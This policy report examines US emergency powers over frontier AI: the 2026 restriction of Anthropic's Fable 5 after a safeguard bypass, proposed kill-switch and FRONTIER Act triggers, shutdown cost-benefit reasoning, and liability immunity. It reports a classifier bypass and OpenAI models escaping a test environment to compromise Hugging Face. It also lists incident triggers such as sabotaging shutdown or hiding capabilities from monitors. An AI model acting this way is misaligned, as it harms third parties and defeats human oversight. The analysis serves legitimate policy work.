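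On June 18, four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department about these gaps in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would end the restriction. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires for identifying an emerging technology.

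Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, gave a partial answer in July when he told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Ordinary license applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. So more departments would have reviewed an application from Anthropic to let one Canadian use Fable 5 than reviewed the original ban.

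Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by Legion's lawyers, who are not neutral, notes that when the controls were withdrawn on June 30, Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The lawyers are right that this leaves other developers uncertain. An EUA is a better model for criteria and conditions than for appeals, because section 564 leaves courts very little room to review the FDA's decisions.

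### The security case

The government never published its evidence, so its case has to be pieced together from officials' remarks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the bypass made a cyberweapon usable and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof." They were also worried about who could use Mythos. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to it.

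Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that a user who got past them would usually reach only ordinary defensive work. In its view, Amazon's researchers had reached only this kind of work. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic later tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

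That result is strong evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new. It doesn't rule out that a more determined person could have used the same opening to get something worse, which is presumably what worried the officials. Anthropic also ran the tests itself. Still, Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government's response was far out of proportion, and more than 80 other security specialists asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

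Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such evaluations. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." Strong safeguards can still leave too much risk, but the government has not explained why it thought these did.

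The suspicion about China would better justify using export law. It fits the military-intelligence rule, and it would explain why officials restored Mythos 5 to US organizations first. But Anthropic said nobody had raised Chinese access in the talks about the order. A letter naming the suspected group would also have been a more normal use of the power than a ban on every foreigner.

### The claim of political pressure

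Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to a US business. In September 2026, a judge on the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for those actions "slim" in an *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ruling did not cover the June order, but it makes it more plausible that officials would act against Anthropic on thin evidence.

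Some events in June also suggest hostility. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went online to celebrate the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities, although an official told Axios that no other model had yet reached the level of Mythos. Talks went more smoothly once Amodei took a smaller part in them.

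Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and several facts support him. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors. The administration had earlier approved 111 more organizations to receive Mythos, and by its own account it spent hours seeking a voluntary withdrawal before it imposed export controls. It lifted those controls within three weeks. On the day the administration partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

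A better explanation for the restrictions on OpenAI is that officials wanted every leading developer to clear powerful models with them first. An executive order issued ten days before the letter had made such reviews voluntary. Kessler told Congress that after the shutdown, companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part in the reviews.

On balance, the evidence suggests that officials had a real security concern but acted hastily and with little trust in Anthropic. Trust had fallen before the launch, when Anthropic added about 50 organizations to the approved list. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to press reports cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. That makes it less likely that Amazon's discovery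 was the only reason for the restrictions, but it fits either a security motive or a political one.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." A company facing a ban has an obvious interest in more procedure, but Amodei had made a similar proposal days before the order, with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favoritism.

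Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on part of what such a process would need, a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale is based on how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first measure, if Anthropic's tests are right, but higher on the last, since it took little more than a request to fix some code. Officials would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model from all its users.

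## What would a law written in advance let officials order?

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill proposed by two members of Congress in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an advanced AI system after a serious incident. Officials had no law for ordering AI shutdowns when they restricted Anthropic's models in June. The bill's main weakness is that officials would have to wait for an incident before acting. Two other House proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would let the Commerce Secretary act on the danger alone. None of the three had become law by early December.

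Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the Kill Switch bill. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress meets in January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will be in a good position to reintroduce it, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus.

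### Which companies would need an off switch

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that offers such a system to others through a hosted service or programming interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

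Fixed thresholds like these can go out of date within months, as the one in California's SB 1047 did. The federal bill therefore requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

If the revenue test applies to each model separately, it excludes every new model, because a model released this June earned nothing last year. Claude Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when the government restricted it. Counting a company's advanced systems together would avoid this problem. DHS could adopt that reading in its first rule, and the sponsors probably meant it, but a company fighting an order would have good reason to argue for the narrower one.

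Covered companies would have to be able to do four things: stop a system from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. In doing so it would have to consider a graduated set of measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is:

- slowing the system down, or limiting its users or computing power
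- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The second and last of these are forms of rollback. DHS would have to consider them but could leave them out of the final rule. Officials could probably order a rollback anyway, since the bill's list of possible orders is not exhaustive, but the company might never have prepared for one.

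### From an incident to an order

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident, provided they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
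- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident, which is very slow for an emergency power. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

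The Secretary of Homeland Security must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The secretary may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident." The company must carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and notify users as far as it can. DHS then checks that the company has complied and reports to Congress.

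The company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, but the petition does not pause the order. The secretary then has five days to decide, and if the secretary does not respond in that time, the petition is considered refused. A company that received a mistaken order at noon on a Monday could therefore be offline until the following Monday without anyone in the department answering its arguments.

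The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. This is an improvement on the medical statutes, which bar most review. But the bill sets no deadline for the court and no end date for the order, so a model could stay offline for months before the court ruled.

DHS could impose penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, but only after notice and a hearing. If a model earns more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, its owner might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to comply. DHS could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would probably be a more effective threat than the penalty.

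### Would the bill have covered the incidents of summer 2026?

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu presents the bill as a response to the June restrictions and to a break-in by OpenAI's models that the company disclosed in July. The bill's text does not clearly cover either incident.

In the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the models were searching for the answers to a benchmark during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the kill-switch bill might not apply, noting OpenAI's statement that the evaluation prompts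 models to attempt advanced exploitation.

OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing and therefore exempt. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The officials would have the better argument, because the exemption is presumably there so that companies can provoke bad behavior safely, and a test that breaks into another company's computers is not safe. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so OpenAI would still have some case.

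Officials would also have to fit the event into one of the four categories. Nobody reported any deaths, and $100 million in damage seems unlikely, which leaves loss of control. OpenAI had told the models to look for exploits, but it presumably did not intend them to attack Hugging Face.

Another problem is that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, so an order could not easily reach the unreleased model. It might reach GPT-5.6 Sol, although DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes that model as pre-release too. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners in June, which may explain the difference. Congress could fix most of this by exempting a test only while it stays inside its controlled environment, and by covering models that a company uses internally.

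The June case is further from the bill's terms. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards probably came from structured testing, and a weak safeguard is not one of the four incidents. Officials who believed attackers were about to exploit the weakness would have had to wait for an attack or rely on export law.

The Kill Switch bill lets the secretary give orders only after an incident has occurred, though some supporters seem to think it goes further. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the sponsors' announcement that the bill would let the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm," which would be close to the PREP Act's trigger. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the passage about what companies must be able to do.

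The triggers can also be too easy to meet, because three of the four require no harm. Suppose a customer tells a coding assistant to fix one program, and it tidies up a second one unasked. Under a literal reading of the trigger, the assistant has pursued a goal that nobody intended and so has caused a loss-of-control scenario. Small failures of this kind are common enough that officials could find grounds for an order against almost any large developer. The main limit would be the proportionality requirement. A trigger this loose would invite the political misuse that Winter and Bullock worry about. Requiring a realistic prospect of serious harm would narrow the trigger without forcing officials to wait for the harm to occur.

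### Acting on a risk

Both medical laws let officials act on a future threat. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would do the same for AI by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." Because it covers internal use, it could have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model.

The process has two stages. The secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer must get a chance to respond and fix the problem before the order is issued, unless the danger is too close to wait. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

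Every order would have to describe the dangerous circumstances, set a timetable, state the criteria for lifting the order, and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The June letter to Anthropic had no exit criteria and described no repair that would remove the danger. An order could apply only to certain users or uses, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. Officials could therefore restrict a model until its developer installed a better filter, without banning it for everyone.

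An order would normally extend to any model the developer makes by modifying the banned one, and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. Otherwise a company could avoid the order by slightly retraining a dangerous model and renaming it. But the same rule would cover a model whose flaw had been trained away. Its developer would need the order to make an exception, or would have to apply to have it lifted, and the secretary could take 14 days to answer. Earlier versions were not made from the banned model, so the order would not cover them unless it named them. The drafting therefore happens to make returning to an earlier version faster than releasing a repaired one, which is sensible on the first night of an emergency but less so in the second week.

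Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote this version together. Hashim and colleagues reported that Trahan has since revised the bill and that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary would get this power almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. If that measure is among those delayed,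 officials could halt a model during the first 18 months but would have little new information to help them decide when to do so.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

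| Proposal | Who could give the order | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | The model poses "a serious and immediate danger" |
| Anthropic's draft | The federal government | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured |

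Anthropic would prefer a high threshold, since it sells the models that officials might block. But a numerical threshold, unlike the vague standard in the hydroxychloroquine case, would give an official under pressure to punish a company grounds to refuse when the evidence fell short. The number would still be less precise than it looks, because nobody can forecast whether a cyberattack will injure 40 people or 60.

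All three forward-looking triggers are narrower than the PREP Act's "credible risk" of a future emergency. They should be, since a mistaken shutdown does far more immediate harm than a mistaken medical declaration. But under them, officials could do nothing about a model that might help someone build a weapon over the next two years, because that danger is not imminent.

The incident trigger's one advantage is that a court can more easily check whether something happened than whether it was about to happen. A law could use both kinds of trigger, allowing a short order based on a well-founded fear and a longer one only after an incident or a full technical assessment. The FRONTIER Act's two stages come close to this.

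### What a rollback needs in practice

A company can turn a model off quickly. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Anthropic's shutdown in June took less than five hours. Officials would probably take longer to decide than the company would to comply, especially if three of them had to confer first.

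OpenAI's figure shows that a company can stop its own computers, but not that its customers can cope when it does. A hospital or a bank that depends on a model needs something to use in its place, so a rollback takes much more preparation than a shutdown.

The developer must first have kept an earlier version in working order. That requires the old weights, the software that runs them, the filters that went with them, and enough spare computing power to serve everyone who switches over. When a company stops a model under an order, the Kill Switch bill requires it to preserve that model's weights, which would help investigators, but the bill itself does not require the company to keep the previous model ready.

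For a rollback to work, the earlier model must also lack the flaw. In June, every other model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit from Amazon's report, so if the exploit had been as dangerous as officials feared, an older model might have been no safer. Officials ordering a rollback would need someone to try the same attack on the older model before customers moved to it.

Services built on the model need fallbacks too. For example, a hospital might use a model to summarize patients' notes at each change of shift. After a rollback, the older model might accept only shorter documents, or arrange its summaries differently, so that the hospital's software put an allergy warning in the wrong place. The hospital could find these problems in a drill by using the older model for a day while staff checked the results. Without a drill, it might not discover them until an actual rollback had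 affected a patient's care.

Shutting down agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, raises a further difficulty. If an agent is moving a company's payroll to a new bank when its model stops, some employees may be paid twice and others not at all. The developer and its customers would have to agree beforehand which tasks an agent should finish, undo, or immediately drop. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes the general point that a legislature can authorize a shutdown in a sentence, but whether anyone has tested the procedure is a harder question.

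The Kill Switch bill would require DHS to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but it does not expressly require the secretary to consider that risk again before giving an order. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which is different from being proportionate to the disruption the order would cause. A system that hid something from its monitor might justify an immediate stop if it wrote advertisements, but a slower one if it helped balance a power grid.

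Finally, an order can work only if someone controls the model's weights. When a model runs only on the servers of its developer or a few cloud companies, an order to those firms can affect every user. But once the weights have been published or stolen, the developer cannot recall the copies other people hold.

Neither bill solves the problem of openly released models. The Kill Switch bill applies to systems that a company offers through a hosted service or similar mechanism, so a company that only publishes weights is probably outside it, although DHS must consider how a company releases its weights when it updates the definitions. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind people who knowingly act together with the developer, but not a stranger who already has a copy. Lieu argued for quick passage in August by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models," according to his office's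 *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A shutdown order would work on those models, but officials have real control over openly released ones only before release. Afterwards they would have to rely on protecting the likely targets, for example by patching the software that the model can attack.

### When is it worth stopping a model?

A rough calculation helps to show how sure officials would need to be. All the figures in it are invented, except that 18 days is about how long the June restrictions lasted. Suppose that shutting down a model costs its owner and users C = $10 million a day for d = 18 days, and that with probability p the shutdown averts harm worth H = $10 billion. The shutdown pays if

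p × H > C × d.

The right-hand side is $180 million. Dividing that by $10 billion gives a break-even probability of 1.8%, so officials should stop the model if they think there is more than about a one-in-56 chance that doing so will prevent the disaster. The answer depends heavily on the size of the harm:

| Harm averted (H) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $100 million | Never pays |
| $1 billion | 18% |
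| $10 billion | 1.8% |
| $100 billion | 0.18% |

The first row matches the damage threshold in the Kill Switch bill, and the second matches the one in Anthropic's draft. With these costs, an 18-day shutdown would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to prevent another $100 million incident. H excludes damage that has already happened, because no order can undo it. A past incident matters to the calculation only as evidence of what the model may do next, which is another reason not to require one for every order.

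Here, p is the chance that the shutdown *prevents* the harm, which is lower than the chance that the harm occurs. Suppose officials believe there is a 5% chance that attackers will use the model to cause the $10 billion disaster. If four in five of those attackers could switch to a rival's model, a shutdown would have only a 1% chance of preventing the disaster and would no longer be worth its cost. This is why it mattered so much in June whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. A shutdown may also only postpone the harm, unless the developer uses the 18 days to fix the flaw.

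The calculation compares a shutdown only with doing nothing, but officials usually have other choices. Suppose the chance of disaster is still 5%, but a full shutdown would certainly prevent it. The shutdown's expected benefit is then $500 million, or $320 million after costs. Now suppose a rollback would prevent the disaster nine times out of ten and cost only $2 million a day, because most customers could keep using the older model. Its expected benefit is $450 million and its cost is $36 million, which leaves $414 million. The rollback is therefore the better decision, even though the shutdown easily passes the break-even test.

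Officials also don't have to commit to 18 days at the start. One day offline costs $10 million in this example and may be enough for engineers to learn whether the danger is real. An order that officials must reconsider daily at first could therefore be justified on much weaker evidence than one lasting several weeks.

The calculation also adds up losses that fall on different people. The company and its customers bear the losses from a shutdown, while the benefit goes to people who may never know they were in danger. Some of the losses are not financial. If security teams were using the model to find and repair flaws, a shutdown could make a cyberattack more likely, and if hospitals depended on it, patients could die. Putting a dollar value on deaths lets officials compare the losses on each side, but it does not settle whether they may impose a certain loss on one group to spare another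 group an uncertain one.

The hardest number to estimate is p. The FDA had trial data when it judged Pfizer's vaccine, but officials have no comparable record of AI disasters from which to estimate p. One competent official could easily put it at 0.5% and another at 5%, on opposite sides of the break-even point. A law can require officials to explain their estimates and consult people who have tested the model, but it cannot make the estimates reliable.

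Even if the estimates were perfect, most shutdowns would look like mistakes afterwards. At a probability of 1.8%, about 55 of every 56 would prevent nothing. Officials who had stopped several models with no visible result would face pressure to wait for proof the next time, much as Neustadt and Fineberg feared after the swine flu program of 1976. A written finding like the one in the FRONTIER Act would at least let Congress and the courts judge a shutdown by what officials knew when they ordered it.

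## Which emergency acts by AI companies should be immune from lawsuits?

An AI company has the strongest claim to immunity when the government orders it to withdraw a model, because it cannot lawfully refuse. Its claim is weaker when it releases a partly tested safeguard or works with competitors on safety, and weakest when its own model causes the harm. Debates about AI immunity often confuse these situations, although US law already has separate precedents for most of them.

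| What the company did | Existing US model | In force on December 5, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed a government order | Defense Production Act, section 707 | Yes, permanently |
| Deployed a safeguard early | SAFETY Act of 2002 | Yes, permanently |
| Agreed with competitors on joint action | Defense Production Act, section 708 | Yes, permanently |
| Shared information about threats | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Yes, until December 11 |
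| Released a model that caused harm | None | No |

Only an immunity for harm caused by the model itself would be about as broad as the PREP Act's. The existing laws each address one fear, and most of them still let injured people sue someone.

### Obeying a government order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry for national defense, for example by making a company fill government orders first. Section 707 of the Act is the main US example of compliance immunity, which protects a company only from liability for losses caused by obeying an order. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Protection for obeying invalid orders would matter in an AI emergency because a company may have to obey within hours,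 long before a court can decide whether the order was lawful.

In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court read section 707 broadly, holding that it could excuse an aircraft maker for delivering jets late after putting military orders first at the government's informal request. The Supreme Court read it more narrowly in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). Chemical companies that had made Agent Orange for the government settled with sick veterans and then asked the government to reimburse them. The Court refused, because section 707 gives a company a defense in court but does not require the government to reimburse it.

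Section 707 has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) and the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, but most of the powers to give orders expire. Those powers lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A stopgap funding law from early September, described in GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, extends them only to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). If Congress does nothing by then, the immunity will remain but there will be few new orders for it to cover.

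A bill to renew the powers until 2031 passed a House committee by 41 votes to 0 in April. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would let the president put government contracts first only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president currently needs no such declaration.

None of this protects a company that obeys an order issued under another law. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic relied on export law, so section 707 did not apply. The AI Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act, and the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives contains no immunity for obeying an order. Customers could therefore sue a developer for shutting down a model, even though the developer could have faced heavy penalties for refusing.

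The danger is probably smaller than it sounds, because contract law often excuses a company when a government order prevents it from performing, and many commercial contracts say so expressly. When Legion LegalTech lost access to Fable 5 in June, it sued the government, not Anthropic. But a contract defense does not work against an injured person who never signed the contract, and a customer could argue that a company that obeyed an unlawful order did so voluntarily.

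Compliance immunity would close that gap with few drawbacks, as long as it covers only what the order required. For example, a developer ordered to withdraw a model by midnight could still be sued for failing to tell the hospitals that use it. Congress could make the immunity conditional on giving users the notice that the Kill Switch bill already requires. However, a fully protected company would have less reason to challenge a bad order, although it would still lose revenue every day the model was offline.

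### Deploying a safeguard early

If a hastily written filter or patch hurts someone, the developer would usually face a negligence claim. Courts then ask whether the developer took the precautions a reasonably prudent person would have taken, given the foreseeable risks, the severity of the potential harm, and the burden of preventing it (AI Frontiers, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, 2025).

That standard already makes some allowance for emergencies. Six hours of testing might be careless for a routine update but reasonable while attackers are breaking into water systems. Nobody appears to have documented an AI company holding back a safeguard for fear of lawsuits. So the case for a special immunity is weaker than it was for the swine flu vaccine in 1976, when insurers withdrew coverage.

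If Congress wanted an immunity law anyway, the SAFETY Act of 2002 would be a better starting point than the PREP Act. Congress passed it after the September 11 attacks, when makers of security products such as bomb detectors worried that a single missed attack could ruin them. A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security before any attack, and the department considers whether the technology works, how large the liability risk is, how exposed the public would be without the technology, and whether the seller would probably withhold it without legal protection. The PREP Act doesn't require anyone to consider whether a particular product would be withheld without protection.

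If DHS approves the technology, it sets an amount of insurance that the seller must carry. After a terrorist attack, injured people can sue only the seller, only in federal court, and for no more than that amount. They cannot get punitive damages. DHS can also grant a higher level of protection, which normally defeats a suit completely unless the seller won its approval through fraud or willful misconduct. Technology still in testing can get temporary protection, which is perhaps the nearest thing in US liability law to an EUA.

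Software can qualify, so a company could in principle apply today for protection for an AI filter. But the protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that an act of terrorism has occurred. Without that finding, it would not help a company whose filter blocked a hospital's urgent request or whose AI agent caused damage. The review also normally takes months, which is too slow for a filter written during an emergency.

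An AI version could use a broader trigger and approve classes of safeguard in advance, such as filters that leave the underlying model unchanged. It should keep the insurance requirement, which gives injured people a source of payment and insurers a reason to ask how well the company tests. The scheme would fail if insurers refused to cover AI safeguards at any price.

The case for immunity would be stronger if Congress adopted strict liability for AI, under which developers must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. A company that rushed out a slightly faulty filter could then no longer defend itself by showing that it had done its best in the time available.

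### Cooperating with competitors

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and concern for safety is a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. If AI companies agreed to delay a powerful model, a court could reject a safety defense for the same reason.

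Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

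The claim looks weak on the reported facts. Antitrust plaintiffs have to show an actual agreement, and public calls by several executives for the same policy are not enough. The law also generally protects companies that lobby the government together. Still, because of the suit, a cautious lawyer may now advise a company to stay out of the next safety meeting.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance is quick to write and easy to correct. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidance in 2014 telling companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. But guidance does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and the plaintiffs who sued in September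 were private subscribers.

Congress went further than the 2014 guidance when it passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from lawsuits for monitoring their own networks, or other people's with written consent, and for sharing signs of an attack with each other or the government. It also exempts the sharing from antitrust law, but doesn't exempt price-fixing or boycotts. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

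The Act would cover some AI safety information. It protects information about methods of defeating a security control, which might include a trick for getting a model to break into computers. It almost certainly would not cover test results showing that a model can help someone design a virus.

The protection has also lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and will expire again on December 11 unless Congress acts. A coalition of 35 industry groups wants lawmakers to renew it until 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* and *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision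 on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies remain protected for what they shared before a lapse, but a lapse makes them hesitate to share new warnings, including ones that could be urgent.

Sharing a warning is much easier to defend than agreeing to act on it together. Suppose four developers want to promise each other that none will release a model with a certain hacking skill until all of them have a working filter for it. That restricts what customers can buy, and guidance alone would be a thin defense. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is designed for agreements like this. The process, which the U.S. Code sets out, is demanding:

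- The president, or a senior official with delegated power, finds conditions that may directly threaten national defense and invites companies to talk.
- A government official chairs the meetings, with the Attorney General and the FTC represented. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and makes a full transcript.
- The official who will run the agreement certifies that it is necessary. The Attorney General must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably do the job.
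- The agreement lasts five years and can be renewed. Officials supervise it throughout and can end it at any time.

A company that follows the agreement then has a defense to federal and state antitrust claims. The company must prove that its conduct fell within the agreement, and it loses the defense if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. Section 708 also gives a company a defense to breach-of-contract claims if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out the agreement in an emergency, though the company must still limit the damage as far as possible. A developer that delayed a promised model under such an agreement could raise this defense against a customer who had already paid.

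These conditions make a secret cartel difficult, but meeting them takes time. President Trump delegated the power to start such talks over COVID-19 on March 27, 2020, and the resulting agreement on medical supplies took effect in August. The law allows a faster process for events that damage or destroy critical infrastructure, but that would come after the harm. AI companies and officials would do better to negotiate an agreement before an emergency and leave only the detailed plans until one occurs. Section 708 is permanent, so they could start without a new statute if the president were willing to make the finding about national defense.

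### Harm caused by the model itself

The PREP Act protects people who supply a remedy, but it would not protect someone who released the virus. In an AI emergency, the same developer may be responsible for both the dangerous model and the fix. The need for speed can justify shielding the developer from lawsuits over the fix, but not over the model, because the developer designed and released the model before the emergency.

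Some proposals would protect developers anyway, as a safe harbor that applies all year round. Others would make it easier to sue them.

| Proposal | Effect on developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Immune from the largest disasters | Returned to the state Senate's Assignments committee in May 2026 |
| RISE Act | Immune when a professional uses the AI for a client | Introduced in the US Senate in June 2025, not law |
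| AI LEAD Act | Liable under federal product liability rules | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, not law |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Liable under state product liability rules | Template for state legislators |
| Strict liability model bill | Liable for catastrophes without proof of fault | Template, July 2026 |

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which OpenAI supported, comes closest to the PREP Act. A developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A critical harm means at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a person.

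This has the strange result that people seriously injured in an attack could sue a developer whose carelessness helped the attacker if there were 99 of them, but not if there were 100.

The conditions are also lenient. A developer would have to follow its safety protocol only until it released the model. The protocol must describe how the developer would respond to a disaster, but the developer would keep its immunity even if it didn't respond that way. A developer could skip the documents for a new model if it reasonably expected no material change from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code for AI developers or by giving a federal agency access for testing, as long as it had a similar protocol.

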